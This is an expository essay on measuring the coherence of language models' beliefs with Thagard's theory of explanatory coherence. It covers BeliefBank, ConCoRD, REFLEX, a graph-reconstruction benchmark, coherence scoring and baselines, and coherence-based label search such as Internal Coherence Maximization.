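| A second language model | It can judge explanations as well as logic | It may share the tested model's mistakes |
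| The tested model | The model's answers face its own view of what supports what | A model that draws few links has few to violate |

With any of the first three, the tester scores the model against someone else's view of what supports what.

### Rules from a database

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) took the links in *BeliefBank* from ConceptNet, a hand-checkable database of everyday knowledge. They chose 121 general concepts, such as "mammal", and turned facts about them into rules. The entry that dogs have tails became "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". To identify conflicts, they assumed that two categories directly under the same heading exclude each other, as "bird" and "fish" do. This gave 1,836 if-then rules and 388 pairs of mutually exclusive categories. They applied both sets to 85 animals and plants and put the resulting questions to Macaw, a question-answering model.

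A program called a constraint solver then corrected the answers. Changing an answer adds a penalty that depends on the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule adds a penalty equal to the rule's weight. The solver looks for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty. In an invented example, Macaw labels "a swallow is a bird" as true with a confidence of 0.9 and "a swallow is a fish" as true with a confidence of 0.6, and the rule against being both has a weight of 1. Keeping both answers adds a penalty of 1, changing the bird answer adds 0.9 and changing the fish answer adds 0.6, so the solver changes the fish answer. In the experiment, the corrections made the answers more consistent and more accurate.

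The rules differ from Thagard's constraints because they work in one direction. A cat with a tail does not break the rule that dogs have tails, but it leaves a positive constraint between "X is a dog" and "X has a tail" unsatisfied, because the first proposition is false and the second is true. A poodle is neither a bird nor a fish, which breaks no rule but leaves a negative constraint between "X is a bird" and "X is a fish" unsatisfied, because both propositions are false. A tester who converted the database into Thagard's constraints would take points off a model for getting these cases right. The rules also have exceptions. Manx cats often have no tail, and a model that gets this right would lose points under a rule that cats have tails.

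### Links from a classifier

An inference classifier is a model trained to estimate whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues used one in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) to link a model's answers as they came in. Their system, ConCoRD, needs no list of rules. In one illustration, a model's top answer for the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan is Tbilisi. The classifier detects a contradiction, and a solver changes the second answer to the model's next-ranked one, Kabul. The solver weighs the model's confidence in each answer against the classifier's confidence in each link, using a setting tuned on separate questions to determine how much each counts.

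Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on the BeliefBank questions with two sizes of Macaw. They measured consistency as the share of the database's rules that the answers followed, counting only rules whose "if" part the model accepted. ConCoRD raised consistency from 83.5% to 92.0% for the smaller model and from 87.1% to 94.7% for the larger one. When they gave the solver the database's own rules instead of the classifier's links, the larger model's consistency reached only 93.6%, even though it was measured against those same rules, and its accuracy was also lower. The classifier had probably learned facts about animals in its own training, and some of these affected the answers through its links. If so, a score based on those links partly measures how well the tested model's answers match what the classifier learned about animals.

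### Links from the model itself

In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) had the model supply the links as well as the answers. Their system, REFLEX, starts from a possible answer and works backwards to statements that would support it. For "whales breathe air", these might be "whales are mammals" and "mammals breathe air". The system records whether the model believes each statement, and how confident it is in the statement and in the inference. A solver then changes answers to minimise contradictions in the network. This raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without reducing overall accuracy.

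Having the model draw the links itself comes closest to testing it by its own standards. But a model that fails to detect a conflict between two claims will draw no link between them, so accepting both won't lower its score. In the extreme case, a model could draw one obvious link, satisfy it, and get a perfect score. The tester therefore has to check how well the model draws links before giving much weight to how well it satisfies them.

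### Why corrected answers are not evidence about the model

The solver makes the stored list of answers more consistent but doesn't change the language model's parameters, so in a fresh conversation the model will name Tbilisi again. A solver that gave no weight to the original answers could make answers chosen by coin flip obey the rules just as well. The relevant figures for testing the model are therefore those from before the correction, when the two versions of Macaw broke roughly one in six and one in eight of the applicable rules.

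A second part of BeliefBank is more informative about the model. Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but when Kassner and colleagues put its own earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish into the prompt, it answered that they don't. So Macaw could use the link between being a fish and having gills when the prompt included its earlier answer, but it had not done so unaided. A tester could use the same method to find out which links a model can use, and then check whether its answers in separate conversations are consistent with those links.

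### How well language models recover a known network

Ordinary propositions have no established set of correct links, because people disagree about which propositions support which. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, avoided this problem by starting with the network. They generated positive and negative links at random, wrote propositions to match, and asked models to recover the links from the propositions. Their paper is the first version of the benchmark paper later retitled *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference*.

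One of their examples uses rooms:

- a: The living room is hot.
- b: The living room is cold and the kitchen is cold.
- c: The kitchen is bright.
- d: The kitchen is hot and the bedroom is hot.
- e: The living room is bright and the bedroom is cold.

A negative link joins two propositions that give the same room opposite properties, so a conflicts with b, b with d, and d with e. A positive link joins two propositions that mention the same room without contradicting each other, such as a and e. Propositions with no room in common, such as a and c, have no link.

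To write such a set for a given network, the algorithm sorts the links into groups in which every proposition is linked to every other, and assigns each group its own room. It then divides each group's negative links into stars, each with one proposition at the centre and those it conflicts with around it. The central proposition gets a property, such as "hot", and the others get its opposite. In the test, letters replaced the rooms and properties, as in "q1 is P and q2 is not P", which gives a model little chance to rely on general knowledge.

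Huntsman and Thomas made 76 networks of 5 to 23 propositions. Half were sparse, with links between about 20% of the pairs in a typical network, and half were dense, with links between about 73%. Nine models each received all of a network's propositions in a single prompt. The score, micro F1, is 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The table gives the averages for the version that stated every property with certainty.

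| Model | Sparse networks | Dense networks |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| o1-mini | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Sky-T1-32B | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

In other versions, each property had a number showing how far it applied, and a model had to treat anything rated 0.5 or higher as having the property. This made little difference. In one such case, o1-mini reconstructed a network of 21 propositions without a mistake.

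The scores on sparse networks are less impressive than they look. Huntsman and Thomas describe the score as covering unlinked pairs as well as linked ones. If every pair counts equally, a model that drew no links would score about 0.8 on a typical sparse network but about 0.27 on a dense one. Dense networks therefore better test whether a model can find links, and even the best model was far from perfect on them. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may do much better.

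### Compatibility and support

Even a model with a perfect score on this benchmark would not be a good judge of Thagard's constraints. "The living room is hot" and "the living room is bright" are compatible, but neither explains the other or gives any reason to believe it. A positive constraint between them would make it less coherent to believe that the room is hot and dark than that it is hot and bright, and nothing in Thagard's principles supports that.

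The difference also matters in a comparison with Thagard's own work. In 1992, he modelled the decision of the captain of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The captain had to judge whether an approaching aircraft was a civilian airliner or an F-14 fighter about to attack. Thagard drew 36 links between 21 propositions. Huntsman and Thomas had ChatGPT 4 rate the consistency of the same 36 pairs, ten times each, and compared the median ratings with Thagard's. They looked at the four largest disagreements, found ChatGPT's rating more reasonable in every case, and called its performance "superhuman".

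One of these disagreements concerns "the aircraft was an F-14" and "the aircraft was taking off". Thagard gave them a negative link, but ChatGPT correctly rated them as consistent, since fighters take off too. In Thagard's network, however, the take-off is part of the hypothesis that the aircraft was an innocent airliner, and his theory makes rival explanations conflict even when both could be true. Huntsman later acknowledged that Thagard had recognised the two as consistent and made them conflict for technical reasons. ChatGPT also had an easier task than Thagard, because it rated only pairs that he had already chosen to link.

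When Huntsman applied the method to famous arguments, he repeated the linking step several times and combined the networks. In *Inherit the Wind*, a play about a trial over the teaching of evolution, the best division exactly separated the claims of the two opposing lawyers. For a transcript of the 2025 meeting between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, he averaged only five runs. The best division put three claims in favour of diplomacy and an early ceasefire on one side and three about Russia's broken agreements on the other. The links could not determine which three to accept, so he gave data priority to the proposition that Russia had occupied Ukrainian territory since 2014 and had repeatedly broken agreements.

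His third example is harder to assess. In the Melian Dialogue, the historian Thucydides has Athenian envoys demand that the island of Melos surrender. The best division put the Athenian warning that hope is unreliable on the same side as the Melians' claim that the unpredictability of war gives them hope. Huntsman takes this as a sign that the warning fits the Melian position. It could equally be a mistake, since a warning against hope does little to support hoping. Huntsman used the median of 30 runs, which settled quickly as he added runs. The result is therefore repeatable, but a model can make the same mistake in every run.

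Reusing the prompt for this work in a test of belief could also make the test circular. The prompt instructs the model to ignore whether the propositions are true, but also to give the lowest rating to a pair in which one is true and the other false. A model that followed the second instruction would put negative links between the propositions it accepts and those it rejects, and its own answers would then automatically satisfy those links.

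### Thagard on language models as judges of explanation

To draw Thagard's links, a judge has to recognise what explains what. In his 2024 tests, Thagard found that ChatGPT could invent and evaluate explanations in many subjects. In his 2026 manuscript, he reports that it picked the best of several competing theories in more than 20 subjects. For example, it preferred human energy use to random fluctuation as an explanation of global warming. He also gave it a version of a well-known experiment in which children work out which objects set off a machine. He changed the objects' name from "blickets" to "goobles" so that ChatGPT couldn't look up the answer, and it still identified the right object and gave causal reasons.

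The global warming example is weak evidence, because the preferred explanation appears in many texts. The goobles example is better evidence, although the model may still have recognised the rest of the experiment. Other researchers have tested models on everyday stories, medical diagnosis and facts missing from a logical puzzle, but *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) warns that it is often hard to tell whether a model has become better at explaining or just more familiar with one subject or answer format. The paper proposes a training method that rewards a model partly for getting the direction of an explanation right, an ability that a judge of Thagard's constraints also needs. For example, rain explains a wet street but not the reverse, even though the resulting constraint between them is symmetrical.

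A language model could judge explanations when asked without having beliefs that constrain one another. Thagard suspects that training gives ChatGPT "something like an overall coherent representation of a domain". If one document gives Toronto as the capital of Canada, others that give Ottawa will outweigh it. But this could happen separately for each fact, as in an opinion poll, without linking one fact to another. Thagard treats the question as open and suggests a project to show that training produces the constraints his theory needs. When he asked ChatGPT whether it used explanatory coherence to choose between theories, it answered no. That answer is weak evidence, because a model's description of its method may come from texts about language models rather than from access to its own workings.

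### Choosing the links for a test

A tester who uses a language model as the judge should ask it whether one proposition would help explain the other, or whether the two compete to explain the same thing. Asking only whether both could be true brings back the problem of the hot, bright living room. The judge should also work in separate conversations and without seeing the tested model's answers, so it can't fit the links to those answers.

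It makes sense to score the same answers twice, once with outside links and once with the tested model's own. If the model scores high only on its own links, it could have an unusual but orderly view of the subject, or it could have drawn very few links. To tell these apart, the tester can mix in some pairs with an undisputed link and report how many of them the model found. A model could also score high only on the outside links, because it can know many true facts, which fit together anyway, without being able to say which facts support which.

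The weights on the links also need to be chosen carefully. Kassner and colleagues chose theirs to make the corrected answers as accurate as possible on 1,072 practice facts. This makes sense for improving a system, but a test of coherence that used such weights would partly reward accuracy. Huntsman and Thomas mostly give every link the same strength. A tester could also start with equal weights, then check whether other reasonable weights change the result.

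### Conflicts between three claims

Thagard's constraints join only two propositions at a time, no matter who draws the links. Mitchell and colleagues open their paper with a model that accepts that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but denies that a sparrow has feet. Any two of these positions are compatible, but all three together are not. The same problem arises whenever someone accepts both premises of an argument but rejects its conclusion, so a test that misses such cases misses a very common kind of incoherence.

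Pairwise links cannot represent a contradiction that arises only when three propositions are taken together. Suppose a tester uses the propositions "a sparrow is a bird", "birds have feet" and "a sparrow has no feet", and puts a negative constraint of weight 1 between each pair. Accepting all three satisfies none of the constraints, as it should. But accepting any two and rejecting the third satisfies only two of the three constraints, although it is consistent. Rejecting all three also satisfies none, although it involves no contradiction. Other weights don't help, because W, the total weight of the satisfied constraints, stays the same when accepted and rejected propositions swap places.

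Many of the rules in BeliefBank avoid the difficulty by treating one of the three claims as given. "Birds have feet" becomes a fixed link between being a bird and having feet, which the solver can't drop. This works if the tested model accepts the rule, but a model that doesn't accept it can lose points for answers that are consistent with its other beliefs.

A better solution is to let one link join several propositions. In *Language Models with Rationality*, a rule can require at least one of a list of conditions to hold. For the sparrow, the conditions would be that a sparrow is not a bird, that birds don't have feet, or that a sparrow has feet. There are eight ways to accept or reject the three claims, and the only one that breaks this rule is the contradictory one, which accepts that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet but rejects that a sparrow has feet. The penalty for breaking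 the rule depends on the confidence in it.

Huntsman and Thomas propose a more general version. For each pair of related propositions, a judge rates how consistent the second is with the first. For each related trio, it rates how consistent the third is with the first two, and how consistent the second and third together are with the first. Larger sets are rated the same way where practical. The ratings become weighted rules for a solver, and data priority can be added as a rule about a single proposition. Huntsman and Thomas have only sketched this method. Available solvers need the rules in a particular logical form, but common ways of translating them into that form distort the weights. Huntsman and Thomas knew of no public program that avoids this.

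The number of ratings is another obstacle, since a hundred propositions form 161,700 trios, and each trio needs several ratings. Until better tools exist, a tester could keep Thagard's score for pairs and separately count how often the model accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion in a list of short arguments.

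## Scoring how well the answers fit together

Once a tester has a model's answers and the links between them, they can calculate the coherence score by simple addition. Interpreting the score is much harder, because a model can score high without having anything like a system of beliefs. An example small enough to check by hand helps with both the calculation and the interpretation.

A house has burned down, and a tester asks a model about four propositions:

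- e1: Faulty wiring caused the fire.
- e2: Someone set the fire deliberately.
- e3: The fuse box burned from the inside.
- e4: The house burned.

Faulty wiring would explain both the fuse box and the burned house, whereas arson would explain only the house. The two causes compete. Because e3 and e4 report observations, accepting either one adds a bonus to the model's score. The table shows invented weights and the resulting scores for three possible sets of answers.

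| Constraint | Weight | Accept e1, e3, e4 | Accept e2, e3, e4 | Accept all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 against e2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| e1 with e3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| e1 with e4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| e2 with e4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bonus for e3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bonus for e4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Of the 16 ways to accept or reject four propositions, only the one that accepts the wiring as the cause reaches a score of 9. The mean score over all 16 is 5, so a model that answered by coin flip would on average get half the available weight.

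The bonuses determine which division scores highest here. Without them, only 6 units of weight remain, and four divisions tie at 5. Such ties are unavoidable without bonuses, because swapping the accepted and rejected propositions never changes W. One of the tied divisions accepts e1, e3 and e4, and swapping gives the one that accepts only e2. Another accepts e1 and e3, and swapping gives the one that accepts e2 and e4. Two of the four reject the proposition that the house burned.

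### Two ratios

W grows with the number of constraints, so a score of 9 can't be interpreted on its own. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest two ways to adjust for this. W/W* divides the score by the total weight of all the constraints, which gives 0.9 for the wiring, 0.8 for arson and 0.7 for accepting everything. W/W_opt divides it by the highest score any division can reach. That maximum is 9 here, so the same answers get 1, 0.89 and 0.78.

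W/W_opt is the fairer measure, because it doesn't penalise a model for failing to satisfy constraints that can't all be satisfied together. Suppose three diseases compete to explain a symptom, with equal negative constraints between them. Accepting one and rejecting the other two satisfies two of the three constraints, and no other division satisfies more. A perfect diagnostician would therefore have a W/W_opt of 1 but a W/W* of only 0.67. A model's W/W* may be lower in medicine than in geography just because medicine contains more rival hypotheses.

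Nobody knows W_opt for most large sets of propositions, but we can always calculate W/W*, which is never higher than W/W_opt. A model with a W/W* of 0.9 has therefore reached at least 90% of the best possible score.

Neither ratio can measure the coherence of part of a network. Thagard and Verbeurgt would like to say that Darwin's theory is more coherent than creationism, but found no clear way to define this, because a theory's coherence also depends on how well its rivals do. A tester who wants to compare a model's views on two subjects therefore has to build a separate network for each.

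### Finding the best division

Scoring a model's answers doesn't require any search, but calculating W_opt and working out what the model ought to conclude both do. The obvious method is to check every division, which Thagard and Verbeurgt call the exhaustive algorithm. It always finds the best one, but each extra proposition doubles the number of divisions. A hundred propositions have about 1.27 × 10³⁰ divisions, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

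A cleverer method that is fast on every network probably doesn't exist. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that finding the most coherent division is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof uses one of these problems, MAX CUT, in which the task is to split a set of points, some of them joined by lines, into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. If each point is a proposition and each line is a negative constraint, the most coherent division is also the best split, so a fast method for coherence would solve MAX CUT. The result concerns the worst case, so particular networks may still be easy.

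Thagard and Verbeurgt's other four algorithms don't guarantee the best division. The incremental algorithm takes the propositions one at a time and accepts or rejects each, whichever adds more weight. It never revises a choice. In the fire example, suppose that ties go to acceptance. If the algorithm starts with e1 (the wiring), it accepts e1 because nothing yet counts for or against it, rejects e2 (arson) because the two conflict, accepts e3 and e4, and ends with a weight of 9. If it starts with e2, it accepts arson, rejects the wiring, and ends with 8. (Thagard and Verbeurgt's written rule sends ties to rejection, which only reverses the two results.) Taking the observations first doesn't help, because if e2 comes next, it gains a unit from the burned house and the algorithm accepts it before reaching the wiring.

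A detective who settles on the first suspect makes the same mistake. Thagard and Verbeurgt think the incremental algorithm may partly describe how people reason when memory and attention are limited. A language model that answers all four questions in one conversation could behave similarly, since each answer can depend on earlier answers but not on later ones. This is another reason to ask each question in a fresh conversation, or at least to vary the order of the questions.

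The greedy algorithm starts from a random division and keeps making whichever single change raises W most, until no change helps. This can correct early mistakes, but it can also stop short of the best division. Suppose the current division accepts arson and rejects the wiring, for a score of 8. Accepting the wiring as well lowers the score to 7, and rejecting arson without accepting the wiring lowers it to 4. Reaching 9 requires changing both at once, which the algorithm cannot do. From a random start, it finds the best division of the fire example about 53% of the time. With five random starts, it finds that division at least once about 98% of the time.

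Thagard's own programs use the connectionist algorithm, which represents each proposition as a unit in a simple neural network. A unit has an activation between −1 and 1. Positive constraints become links that raise a neighbour's activation, and negative constraints become links that lower it. In each round, every unit j adds up its input from the units i linked to it,

net_j = Σ w_ij · a_i(t)

and then all the units change at once:

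a_j(t+1) = a_j(t) · (1 − d) + net_j · (max − a_j(t)) if net_j is above 0

a_j(t+1) = a_j(t) · (1 − d) + net_j · (a_j(t) − min) otherwise

Here max is 1, min is −1, and d is a small decay, such as 0.05, that pulls every activation back towards zero. When the activations stop changing, the units above zero count as accepted.

To run this on the fire example, we can divide the weights by 20 so that the activations change gradually, and give e3 and e4 a constant bonus input of 0.1 each. All four units start at 0.01. After two rounds, e1 (the wiring) is at 0.018 and e2 (arson) is at 0.012, because both observations support e1 and only one supports e2. e2 rises to about 0.04 before e1 pushes it below zero. The network settles with e1 at 0.77, e3 at 0.73, e4 at 0.68 and e2 at −0.62. Unlike W, these activations also give a degree of acceptance for each proposition. Thagard and Verbeurgt cite experiments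 in which such activations correlated strongly with how confident people were in explanations.

Such a network is not guaranteed to settle, or to find the best division if it does. But Thagard's networks for historical and legal cases, some with more than 150 propositions, all settled in fewer than 200 rounds.

Semidefinite programming does come with a guarantee, since Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that it reaches on average at least 0.878 of the optimal coherence. The method replaces each choice between accepting and rejecting a proposition with an arrow in many-dimensional space. A computer can efficiently find the best arrangement, in which the arrows of supporting propositions point the same way as far as possible and those of conflicting propositions point in opposite directions. A random cut through the centre then separates the accepted propositions from the rejected ones. Michel Goemans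 and David Williamson invented the method for MAX CUT, where it has the same guarantee and earlier methods guaranteed only half the optimal weight.

Blaming an arsonist who doesn't exist would still meet this standard, because 0.878 of 9 is 7.9. Blokpoel and van Rooij make the general point in *Coherence* that a division with nearly the highest score can differ from the best one in almost any number of propositions. They also note that no fast algorithm can guarantee a division that resembles the best one (again assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solution). So a model whose answers have a W/W_opt of 0.95 doesn't necessarily agree with the most coherent view on 95% of the propositions.

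### What a model with unconnected facts would score

A model that has memorised its facts separately, like the entries in an almanac, will score high on coherence if most of its answers are right. This is the main problem with using coherence as a test of belief. Even a raw score of 0.8 or 0.9 can't show that a model's beliefs are connected unless we know what a model with unconnected facts would score.

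Assume to begin with that the true answers satisfy every link. If the model gets both of the propositions in a link right, it satisfies the link. If it gets both wrong, it also satisfies the link, since W doesn't change when both sides swap. Only one right answer and one wrong answer break it. If the model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability that it satisfies a link is

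p² + (1 − p)²

| Accuracy p | Expected share of links satisfied |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 |

A model that is right 90% of the time should therefore satisfy 82% of the links even if its answers are unconnected. Only a score above this baseline suggests that the answers constrain one another.

Consider two models that each answer 100 questions, arranged in 50 linked pairs, and each get ten wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, about nine pairs will contain exactly one error, and the model satisfies about 41 of the 50 links. If the ten errors fall in five pairs, the model satisfies all 50. The two models know the same number of facts, but when the second gets something wrong, it also gets wrong what goes with it. If r is the correlation between being right on one question and being right on a linked one, the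 expected share becomes

p² + (1 − p)² + 2r · p(1 − p)

At 90% accuracy the score is 0.82 + 0.18r, where r is the correlation, so a score of 0.91 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. At 99% accuracy even a perfect correlation adds only 0.02 to the score. Easy questions are therefore nearly useless for this purpose, so a tester needs questions the model often gets wrong.

The true answers don't always satisfy every link. If wiring caused the fire, they don't satisfy the link between arson and the burned house, and a model can satisfy that link only by getting exactly one of those two claims wrong. The chance of this is 2p(1 − p), or 0.18 at 90% accuracy. A model earns the bonus for a true observation with probability p. In the fire example, a model with independent errors and 90% accuracy would therefore average 5 × 0.82 + 1 × 0.18 + 4 × 0.9, or about 7.9 out of 10. That is nearly as much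 as the arson story scores, although it doesn't come from any connection between the answers.

A surplus does not prove mutual constraint, because errors can cluster for other reasons, the simplest being that some subjects are harder than others. Suppose a model is always right about famous people and guesses about obscure ones, so that its average accuracy is 75%. The formula gives a baseline of 0.625. But if every link joins two facts about the same person, the model will satisfy all the links about famous people and half of those about obscure ones, or 0.75 of the total. Its errors are independent, and the whole surplus of 0.125 comes from averaging over easy and hard questions. To avoid this, the tester can estimate the accuracy separately for each question and calculate each link's baseline from the accuracies of the two questions it joins.

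A model that tends to say yes will often accept both propositions in a pair. This satisfies a positive constraint, even if both propositions are false, but violates a negative one, which requires accepting one proposition and rejecting the other. Scoring positive and negative constraints separately will reveal this tendency.

The hardest case is one where several wrong answers may come from the same source. For example, a web page that confuses two composers with the same surname may give the wrong birthplace, teacher and language for one of them. A model that memorised these as three separate sentences would make three errors that fit together, but so would a model that learned only the wrong birthplace and inferred the rest. No score calculated from one set of answers can distinguish the two models. Telling them apart requires changing one answer and checking whether the others change to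 match.

### Searching for the most coherent labels

Coherence can also be used to produce answers instead of grading them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, take a model that has only gone through pre-training and a few thousand claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems. They then search for the set of true/false labels that fits together best according to the model. They call the method Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, and its score is

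U = α · Σ log P(label of claim i | claim i and all the other labelled claims) − number of inconsistencies

The sum measures what Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability. For each claim, the prompt contains the other claims with their labels, and the model's token probabilities show how likely that claim's own label is. If all the labels follow one rule that the model can detect, each is easy to predict from the rest. But labelling every claim "true" also makes the labels easy to predict, so ICM subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as labelling both "A is the better answer" and "B is the better answer" as "true". The constant α, which starts at 50, sets the weight of predictability relative to consistency.

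One example in the ICM paper uses the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, along with the reverse of each. Accepting the first two claims and rejecting their reverses is consistent, and so is doing the opposite. Without bonuses, Thagard's W would be the same for both. ICM gives the first option a higher score because the model has learned from its training text what "harmless" means. Pre-training thus partly serves the purpose of data priority in Thagard's theory. ICM also uses the model's own expectations in place of positive constraints, so nobody has to draw them.

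The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labelled claims, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the result if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount D, the search keeps the change with probability e^(−D/T), where T starts at 10 and slowly falls. At the start, a change that lowers U by 1 has a 90% chance of being kept, and after 2,500 steps the chance is still about 40%. In the fire example, a search like this could escape from the arson story by passing through 7 on the way to 9.

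Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on the labels the search had found. On maths solutions, accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. In judging which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and harmless, ICM reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% after training on labels from paid annotators. On the hardest task for people, identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM reached about 80% and human annotators 60%.

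Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain where the accuracy comes from. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the model, a measure closely related to ICM's mutual predictability. In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, while the rest never use it and vary more in their choices. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more popular than mayonnaise, at 35%, but mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, at 30% against 17.5% for mustard and ketchup. Choosing the most popular sauce for each food separately would miss it. According to Qiu and colleagues, a search for coherence can therefore recover information the model already learned in pre-training. It should work when the model's expectations are close to the truth, though they prove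 only a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

Experiments with equally accurate labels come closest to the independent-error baseline. Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels that was as accurate as ICM's but had its errors scattered at random. Models that saw these labels in their prompts did substantially worse than models that saw ICM's. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) repeats the comparison on four other datasets and reports that ICM's labels did better on all of them. The lead was about eight percentage points on two collections of survey questions. These results show that a model's performance can depend on which errors the labels contain, as well as how many. They don't show that a model's ordinary answers form a system, because the search chose the labels for being predictable to that model. The pretrained models in the original study often did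 no better than chance unaided.

Later work also makes ICM look less impressive. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt closed 53–93% of the gap between a model's unaided accuracy and its accuracy with correctly labelled examples, probably because the examples help the model recognise the task. Bootstrapping, a simple method that feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples for the next round, closed 83–100% of the gap when combined with consistency checks. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code with its original settings on the chatbot responses, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

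They also found that the consistency checks for TruthfulQA leaked some information about which answers were correct. One question asks for the biggest European city that isn't a national capital, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. London and Rome contradict each other as answers, so accepting both should count as inconsistent. But the checks grouped answers by whether they were correct and required the same label for every answer in a group. Under these checks, a model that knew only that Rome is a capital would also label London and Moscow correctly. Anyone who uses an answer key to draw the links for a coherence test risks the same mistake, because the score then partly measures accuracy.

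### Coherent labels that miss the truth

Even a flawless search finds only a way of sorting the claims that is natural to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The AI company Anthropic, where many of the researchers work, also says in its summary that ICM doesn't work with long inputs, since many labelled examples have to fit into one prompt.

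A more worrying case is when the claims have a pattern that is more conspicuous to the model than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested bootstrapping, as a less compute-intensive stand-in for ICM, and several methods that look for truth in a model's internal activations. They gave the models a right and a wrong solution to each maths problem and added that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points, whereas adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions usually changed it by less than five.

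The researchers also used political statements that fact-checkers had rated for accuracy. Although the model was prompted to judge whether each statement was factually correct, the labels from bootstrapping and nearly all the other methods matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. When the researchers mixed maths problems with political value judgments, which have no agreed answer, the methods assigned about as much confidence to the political labels as to the maths ones. According to the summary in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), bootstrapping ended up labelling every politically liberal answer as correct. Those labels are highly coherent because they follow a single rule and are easy to predict from one another, but they have nothing to do with the question.

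Searching harder for coherence can make answers less accurate. Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 maths problems in light of its other answers. Accuracy started at 25%. It averaged 46% in each run's best round but only 36% in the last of the 40 rounds, and without an answer key nobody would know which round to stop at. In earlier trials, some runs had collapsed onto a narrow set of answers that fitted together well but were mostly wrong.

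### Whether coherence leads to truth

Philosophers raised this problem long before language models existed. If coherence depends only on how beliefs relate to one another, a coherent system could have no connection to the world, like a well-plotted novel. And for any coherent system, there seem to be equally coherent ones that contradict it.

Such an alternative arises easily in the fire example. We can add a fifth proposition, that the arsonist started the fire inside the fuse box. Together with arson, it explains why the fuse box burned from the inside. Thagard's theory gives less weight to explanations that need more hypotheses, and this one needs two, so its links are weaker, say 0.5 each. The extended arson story gains three such links and scores 9.5. The wiring story also scores 9.5, because rejecting both arson and the new hypothesis satisfies the link between them. The new hypothesis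 also competes with the wiring, but both stories satisfy that constraint. Adding one convenient assumption, with no new evidence, therefore erases the wiring story's clear lead.

Probability theory can show when agreement is evidence of truth. The philosopher C. I. Lewis compared beliefs to witnesses who are individually unreliable but tell the same story. Suppose the probability of arson is 10%, and each witness is twice as likely to report arson if it happened as if it didn't. One report raises the probability to 18%, two raise it to 31%, and ten raise it to 99%. This works only if the witnesses are independent, meaning that once we know whether there was arson, one report doesn't change the probability of the others. If all ten repeat the same newspaper article, they count as one witness, and the probability stays at 18%. A language model's answers could easily be dependent in this way,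 because they may come from the same few texts.

Each witness also needs some credibility. If independent witnesses are each just as likely to report arson whether or not it happened, the probability of arson stays at 10% no matter how many agree. BonJour argued that strong enough agreement could make up for witnesses having no credibility, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson proved him wrong for independent witnesses.

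The encyclopedia also describes results that are worse for coherence theories. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, even if the witnesses are independent and somewhat credible and other things are equal. They constructed two sets of three propositions, one of which is more likely to be true when the witnesses' reliability is low and the other when it is high. A measure based only on the content of the reports has to rank the two sets the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. In 2005, Olsson proved a similar result for two witnesses who report the same thing.

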